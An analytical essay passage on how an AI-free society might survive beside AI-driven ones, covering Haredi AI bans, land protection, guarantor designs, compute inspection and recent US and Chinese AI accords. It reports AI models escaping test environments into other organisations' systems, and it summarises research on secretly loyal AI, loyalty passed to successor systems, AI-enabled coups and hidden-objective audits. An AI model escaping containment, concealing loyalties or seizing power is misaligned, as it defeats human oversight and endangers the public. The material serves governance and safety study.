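The clearest bans on AI so far come from Haredi communities. *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (Israel National News, 2026) reports that senior rabbis of the Gur dynasty have forbidden their followers to converse with AI systems, including for work and automated customer service. It adds that members may use some tools that only produce an output, such as an image, with approval and under supervision. Israel National News also reports that Karlin-Stolin teenagers may not use AI on their own, and that adults may use it only to find specific information they need. Shtetl reports that the Skver Hasidim, whose community centres on the village of New Square in New York State, had issued a ban earlier.

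These rules are difficult to keep. Haredi communities already use phones without browsers, but AI services that work by text message can reach those phones. *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026) describes ultra-Orthodox users in Israel asking AI about faith, money, sex and military service, which people might once have asked a rabbi about.

Work may be harder to keep free of AI than leisure. In 2012 Haredi leaders wanted to ban the internet completely, but they soon settled for filters. Many Haredi families now depend on online business, and some leaders told Keene that AI will become unavoidable in that work. A community that sells to outsiders has to keep up with other sellers. C would face less of this pressure if it produced most of what it needed, but it would probably be poorer.

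Local governments have so far said more about data centres than about AI itself. *The AI Data Center Boom Is Coming for Farmers* (2026), by Food & Water Watch, a campaign group that wants to stop data centres, reports that officials in Hanover County, Virginia, refused to rezone farmland for a 430-acre data centre site, and that Linn County, Iowa, passed strict limits on data centres in February 2026. People in both counties can still use AI as much as they like. Neither these counties nor the Haredi communities are fully AI-free societies, since they rely on economies and governments that use AI.

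### How others might protect C

A guaranteed territory would deal most directly with the danger of being outbid. Fortune (2026) reports that a farmland trust in Pennsylvania paid just under $2 million for the development rights to one farm, so that the land can only ever be used for farming. The farmer's heirs can still sell the farm, but not for a data centre. C could attach the same restriction to its whole valley, and would be wise to do so early, because the price of development rights rises with what developers would pay for the land.

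Local law alone may not protect a society that chooses to live without advanced AI. The AI Now Institute's *Prohibit Rezoning Processes That Transform Agricultural Districts into Data Center Developments* describes a case in Saline, Michigan, where the township board voted four to one against rezoning 575 acres for a data centre and the developer sued. Under the settlement, the project got 250 acres, the community got $14 million, and the rest of the land stays undeveloped or in farming. More than half of the site was spared, but a society that had to make the same compromise over its remaining land every ten years would have little of it left within a few decades.

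A share in common resources could pay for what C cannot produce. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and spreading the returns widely. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to prosper even if wages collapse, because they will have income from investments and other sources. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs, so they have a stake in that conclusion. After 20 years in the example, 1 per cent of A's output would be worth more than everything C produced. People who had renounced the machines might not accept that much. A tenth of 1 per cent would be worth about 13 per cent of C's output. C could spend that on vaccines, clean water and legal fees and still live by its own work.

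Property rights might protect C because A's people need them too. Once machines do the work, people in A live on shares, pensions and public payments, all of which depend on courts that honour old claims. If a court let a company seize C's valley because C was weak, every shareholder in A would have reason to worry. The law could also let AI systems own property and make contracts, so that they would also lose if the legal system broke down.

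This is a good argument as long as A's courts treat C's claims like everyone else's, but they might not. European settlers in North America enforced property rights among themselves while they took land from the people already living there. A would also gain little from keeping C as a trading partner. If trade with C were worth 5 per cent of C's output to A, it would add about 0.04 per cent to A's income by year 20. A would have little reason to take ordinary farmland from C, but a rare mineral under the valley could change that. Secure title also lets owners sell, so it works best with a restriction on how buyers can use the land.

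Limits on outside influence, such as those UniGov would enforce, could slow the loss of young people. The Haredi experience suggests that the limits should cover essential services as well as entertainment. If banks, hospitals and public offices had to offer service from a person on request, C's members could deal with the outside world without breaking their own rules. This service would cost a little more each year as fewer outsiders wanted it, so C might have to pay for it.

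### Living by others' restraint

With all these protections, C would govern itself, but it would not be independent as a country that can defend itself is. Many small countries are in a similar position today. Iceland has no army, yet few people would deny that Icelanders govern themselves. But Iceland's allies want its help and would lose something if another power took it, whereas A could withdraw its protection from C and lose almost nothing.

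C would be safer if the rules that protected it also protected people whom A could not easily ignore. The Amish benefit from property law and religious freedom that millions of other Americans rely on and would fight to keep. Isolated peoples depend much more on special rules that few voters would miss. If the same guarantee protected farmland in both B and C, A could not break its promise to C without alarming B. Even so, outsiders could still decide C's future, and anyone who joined C to escape that would be disappointed.

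### Evidence to look for

Economists could look for early signs of danger to C by tracking how much food, housing and fuel an ordinary day's wage can buy, and what share of national income goes to owners of land and energy. If that share stays small while AI does more of the work, Trammell's reason for doubting that the world will become crowded still holds. If it rises sharply, renters in places like C will suffer first, and guaranteeing territory will become urgent.

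Researchers could compare Amish settlements near large data centres with similar ones elsewhere, and check whether families near the data centres sell more land, move away more often or see more of their children leave the community. Anonymous surveys repeated over several years could show whether people obey the Haredi bans and whether those who obey find it harder to earn a living. If a ban lasts only while AI is of little use at work, that would be a reason for C not to rely on selling to outsiders.

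An independent body could record which isolated peoples' territories now have both legal protection and guards, which have only legal protection, and which have neither, then compare how many groups in each category survive to 2035. This would be a fair test of Survival International's forecast. The comparison should also record what resources lie under each territory, because if a guarantee has only covered land nobody wanted, there is no evidence that it could protect C.

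## Who enforces the rules, and who restrains the enforcer?

A guarantor strong enough to protect C's valley from A could also take the valley for itself. C's people could not escape it by moving, because it would have power over every other society too. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* calls such a guarantor a "non-exitable enforcement layer". According to the survey, the problem probably isn't fatal, since liberals have long accepted a state with power over everyone in it. But it adds that after advanced AI, enforcers may be enormously more or less capable than violators.

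### How strong a guarantor has to be

Suppose ten societies each have a military strength of 10. A guarantor with a strength of 40 could enforce the rules against any one of them, or against an alliance of three, because it could defeat them. But the ten together have a strength of 100 and could overthrow it.

Suppose A then grows to 100 while the other nine don't grow. A guarantor now needs more than 100 to defeat A, and the other nine have only 90 between them. They could resist such a guarantor only with A's help, and A might prefer to make a deal with the guarantor. Once one society is stronger than all the others combined, any force that can defeat it can also defeat the rest.

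The problem is easier if defenders have an advantage. If an attacker needs twice the defender's strength, a guarantor's force of 45 stationed beside C's 10 would stop A's 100. Any three of the smaller societies could together hold off the guarantor's force if it turned on them. Without such an advantage, the smaller societies' safety depends on who controls the guarantor's force and how.

### Collective security

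The societies could promise to join together against any attacker instead of keeping a permanent force. If three of the original ten attack a fourth, the other seven have 70 against the attackers' 30. Not all seven have to act, because the victim and three helpers have 40. If the victim fights and each of the other six has an even chance of helping, at least three help about 66 per cent of the time. That rises to 98 per cent if each has an 80 per cent chance of helping.

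Growth is harder to deal with than an alliance. If A grows by 30 per cent a year while the others do not grow, its strength is 37 after five years, and the other nine could still defeat it easily. But A has attacked nobody, so attacking A would break the rule that the alliance exists to defend. In the ninth year A becomes stronger than the other nine together.

In the United Nations, the strongest members also judge when to enforce the rules. The Security Council can authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. The Council backed the defence of South Korea in 1950 while the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings, and it authorised the war to free Kuwait when no permanent member was willing to protect Iraq. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine. Members also never provided the forces they promised in the UN Charter,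 so the Council has to borrow troops each time. Many people have died because of this weakness, but it has also kept the Council from becoming a world tyrant.

Some libertarians think people can enforce many rules without force. Edward Stringham, in the lead essay of a Cato Unbound debate, writes that the authorities in seventeenth-century Amsterdam enforced only the simplest share contracts. Brokers kept their promises anyway because other brokers boycotted anyone who defaulted. Brokers in London later wrote defaulters' names on a blackboard. A boycott could ruin C, but it would hardly hurt A, which makes everything it needs.

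Hiring a company as guarantor would not help much either. A response essay in the same debate points out that a private community with compulsory fees and a single security firm looks very much like a state.

### A narrow mandate under divided control

A permanent central body could have its own force but few permitted uses for it. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, an online essay, argues that the more urgently a problem calls for central power, the narrower that power should be. Its best example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tries to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The essay argues that if campaigners used the agency to promote feminism in Iran, the agency would lose its credibility and Iran would get nuclear weapons.

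The essay admits that powerful countries can ignore the International Atomic Energy Agency. Some weaker countries can too. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later. The agency inspects and reports but has no army, so its record is weak evidence of whether a body with an army would keep to a narrow mandate.

The essay's cautionary example is the United States government, which began with little more than common defence and economic integration and now runs large programmes in health, education and welfare. The essay suggests that anyone who wants a new central power should agree to give up an old one, which is a useful test of how urgent they think the problem is.

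But a wider mandate can also protect people from their own communities. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock, three years after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent paratroopers to escort the students in. A federal government that dealt only with defence and trade would not have intervened, though the students would still have been free to move to another state.

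The same government had sent troops into Boston in 1854 to help return Anthony Burns, who had escaped from slavery in Virginia. A strong central authority protects the rights that its own law recognises, and in 1854 the law recognised the slaveholder's claim to Burns. A guarantor with power over C's schools could make it easier for a girl there to leave, but its officials would then decide what C teaches.

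It also matters who carries out the guarantor's decisions. The Holy Roman Empire, a union of hundreds of mostly German territories, banned private war in 1495 and set up a common court, but it usually relied on members to enforce rulings against each other. After Protestants in the town of Donauwörth attacked a Catholic procession, the emperor outlawed the town and told Duke Maximilian of Bavaria to punish it. Maximilian occupied it in 1607 and kept it. When Frederick the Great of Prussia invaded Saxony, the empire sent an army against him, but he routed it and its French allies at Rossbach in 1757. Relying on members to enforce rulings thus gave them an excuse to conquer weak offenders, and it did not work against strong ones. Even so, many tiny territories that could never have defended themselves survived inside the empire for centuries.

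Dividing control of the force could make it harder for someone like Maximilian to profit. Suppose the guarantor can act only if seven of the ten societies approve, and each society has a 10 per cent chance of backing a wrongful order and a 10 per cent chance of refusing a rightful one. If they decide independently, a wrongful order gets seven votes about once in 110,000 attempts, and a rightful one fails only about 1 per cent of the time. If all ten had to agree, rightful orders would fail 65 per cent of the time. Under the seven-vote rule, both errors would be far more likely if all ten societies relied on the same AI adviser, because one fault in it could swing every vote.

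*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes another way to divide power, in which people, states, companies and the most capable AI systems check one another. It counts AI as a separate power because of what AI does, without treating it as a person. The plan assumes liberal democracies with market economies, so it offers little guidance about D.

### An AI system with fixed duties

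A guarantor might also be a machine. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a superintelligent "benevolent dictator" that divides the Earth into sectors for different ways of life, including sectors for art, religion, wildlife and tradition. People can move freely between sectors unless they are in the prison sector. The AI forbids people in every sector to harm each other, make weapons or build a rival superintelligence. Each sector also has its own rules, and anyone who breaks one can accept the local punishment or leave the sector forever. If two women fall in love in a sector that imprisons people for homosexuality, they must choose between prison and exile. The AI also teaches every child about the other sectors, as Alexander's UniGov would.

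C would fit easily into such a world. The expense of helping would not stop the AI from responding to D's attack, and it would have no relatives to enrich. But even fixed duties need interpreting. If a laboratory in B makes vaccines with equipment that could also make a pathogen, the ban on weapons might justify inspecting the laboratory, then licensing it, and finally running it. The AI's role could grow this way even if it had no ambition. If it intervened too much or too little, nobody would be strong enough to overrule it.

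Tegmark's "gatekeeper" has only one duty, to stop anyone from building another superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. A single duty leaves less to misread, but the gatekeeper would not stop an ordinary invasion of C or open D's border. His "protector god" helps people so discreetly that many doubt it exists, which would make it hard for them to complain about its mistakes.

People could instead keep the superintelligence under their own control, a scenario Tegmark calls an "enslaved god". The controllers would then be the guarantor, and he thinks they would face difficult trade-offs. They would need some outside influence to keep learning, but too much might make them lose sight of their purpose. Their goals may also need to change to keep fitting the world, but too much change can ruin a good society.

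Current AI systems are not reliable enough to be trusted with any of these roles, including command of the only army. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents.

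### Limits on computing hardware

Societies could also limit how much computing power anyone has, including the guarantor. Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, and few factories can make them, so inspectors could register the chips as they leave the factory and later check how their owners use them. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training, so that inspectors could compare this record with the owner's account of the training.

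Such checks might not need many inspectors. If A has a million registered chips and uses 1 per cent of them for a forbidden project, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip used for the project. But they will find nothing if A uses unregistered chips instead.

A fixed limit on computing also weakens over time. If better methods triple what developers can do with the same chips each year, they can do 27 times as much after three years. Somebody would have to keep lowering the limit and inspecting ever smaller sites, eventually including people's homes. Buterin's brake on computing avoids this because he means it to last only a year or two.

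Hardware limits may be most useful for controlling the guarantor. If its machines needed fresh permission from seven societies every week, an officer who seized them could use them for a few days at most. But D could attack during a week when four societies were refusing permission.

| Design | Failure to act | Growth of mandate | Capture | Correcting mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective security | Common when helping is dangerous | Slow, because members supply the force each time | A majority can turn on a minority | Members can stop sending troops |
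| Narrow body, divided control | Rises with the number of approvals needed | Each emergency is a reason to add powers | Hard if the societies decide independently | Members can replace officials while they control the force |
| AI with fixed duties | Unlikely if it works | Through its own reading of its duties | By whoever trains it | Perhaps impossible |
| Hardware limits | Inspectors miss hidden chips | Inspections spread as methods improve | By chip makers or those who give permission | Easy if the limits expire |

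Divided control and expiring permissions would work well together. Divided control would make the force hard to seize, and if someone seized it anyway, the permissions would expire and leave it useless to them. Both still depend on the force obeying the rules instead of the people nearest to it.

### Soldiers who never refuse

Human soldiers sometimes refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal is an unreliable check, since many armies have obeyed terrible orders, but anyone planning a coup has to worry about it.

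*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this worry, and describes three dangers. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems personally loyal to them. Someone could make AI systems secretly loyal to him while they appeared to serve an institution, and those systems might pass the loyalty on to the systems they helped build. A small group could also have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

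Replacing soldiers with obedient machines could make a coup much easier to keep secret. If a coup needs 100 officers and each has a 5 per cent chance of giving it away, the plot has less than a 1 per cent chance of staying secret. With only three people and an army of machines, that chance rises to 86 per cent.

A guarantor would be an especially tempting target for a coup. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI systems should refuse to help with coups, that outside experts should check them for secret loyalties, and that several developers should supply military AI so that no one person commands enough of it to take over. A guarantor that followed this advice would use machines from several societies, each trained to refuse orders that break the framework's rules. A society's machines might refuse to act against it, though, so no society should supply most of them.

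A reader commented on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* that plotters would have to trust their AI systems completely and could not easily use people to keep those systems under control. If the systems had aims of their own, they could take power themselves. This risk gives a sensible plotter a reason to hesitate, but it would not deter one who is sure the systems are loyal.

### Two states and a few companies

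Societies with unequal power would have to build the guarantor. A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, develop most of the leading AI systems. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, hopeful visions tend to lack a theory of transition. This criticism is especially relevant here because the strongest powers would have to agree to restraints on themselves.

Alex Chalmers, quoted in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, thinks checks on how people use AI cannot change the fact that a handful of laboratories control the best models. He still finds such checks useful, because if professional bodies, universities and open-source communities each set rules in their own fields, the laboratories have to satisfy many institutions instead of capturing one regulator. "Freedom has never depended on power being small," he writes, but on the powerful having to answer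 to more than one authority. He leaves the security of the most advanced models to states, acting alone or together.

One state might win the race for superintelligence and appoint itself guarantor. In IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, President Trump says, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and adds that there will probably be no second place. A winner might enforce a ban on attack very well, but it would have little reason to let anyone else control its force.

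The United States and China could also act as guarantors together. Only two governments would have to agree, and each would have a strong reason to watch the other. But either could block action against itself or its allies, as permanent members of the Security Council do. They might agree on rules that suited them both but did not help a small society that refused AI or a conscript who wanted to leave D.

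A wider body could begin with a task that both powers want done, such as reporting accidents, and admit other countries before it gained any force. The order matters because small countries can bargain for a share of control while the great powers still want their cooperation in tracking chips or inspecting laboratories. Once a joint force exists, small countries will have much less to offer.

### The accord and the dialogue

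On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI.) Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and report to an independent committee of its board. IANS reports that the accord leaves open the possibility of making these steps law.

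Outside auditors could find faults that a company would rather not look for, and the promise to stop models from breaking into other people's systems addresses the kind of accident that hit Hugging Face. But the accord is voluntary and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

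The accord's standard would also miss some of the dangers that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. Auditors would check that a company's controls work as intended, so a company whose head intended its models to be loyal to him could pass. The accord gives customers, other countries and the public no share of control over what the companies build.

The United States and China had reached their own agreement at a summit in Washington a few days earlier. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other.

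Such a channel could stop an escaped test from starting a war, because the government responsible could explain before the other retaliated. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that both governments would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. The White House accord does not require companies to report such incidents. Chris McGuire, a former American official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries now allow.

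Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump then announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or how they would apply. A new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day the leaders met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). They are expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

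US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. Even a written promise might do little to prevent a coup, because one general who approved every order to a million drones would satisfy it. The soldiers of 1991 were a check on their commanders because the plotters needed many of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warns that commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

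The accord and the dialogue therefore offer some protection against accidents, but neither lets one country inspect another, provides for punishing an attacker, or gives anyone a right to leave.

### Testing a guarantor before building one

Researchers could test divided control by having ten teams share command of a simulated force. The organisers would bribe some teams and simulate both false alarms and real attacks. They would compare rules requiring six, seven or eight approvals, measuring how often each rule let the force attack wrongfully or kept it from stopping a real attack. They should then repeat the exercise with every team using the same AI adviser. If errors rose sharply, societies would need separate advisers before they could safely share an army.

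Researchers have already begun to test whether hidden aims in AI systems can be found. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had only an ordinary customer's access, failed. The next step would be for the makers of a much more capable system to give it a loyalty to a particular person and try hard to conceal it. If auditors with full access usually missed that loyalty, no guarantor should rely on AI soldiers, however many societies had approved their orders.

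Events will also provide evidence. If Beijing or Washington learned of an incident through the new channel before newspapers reported it, that would show the channel worked. A much stronger sign would be either country letting the other's inspectors count its AI chips, since a guarantor would need that kind of access everywhere.

Economists could track how much of the world's AI computing power the largest state and the largest company control. Computing power is only a rough guide to military strength, but if one state's share rose towards half, the others would have little time left to agree on a guarantor they could still restrain.
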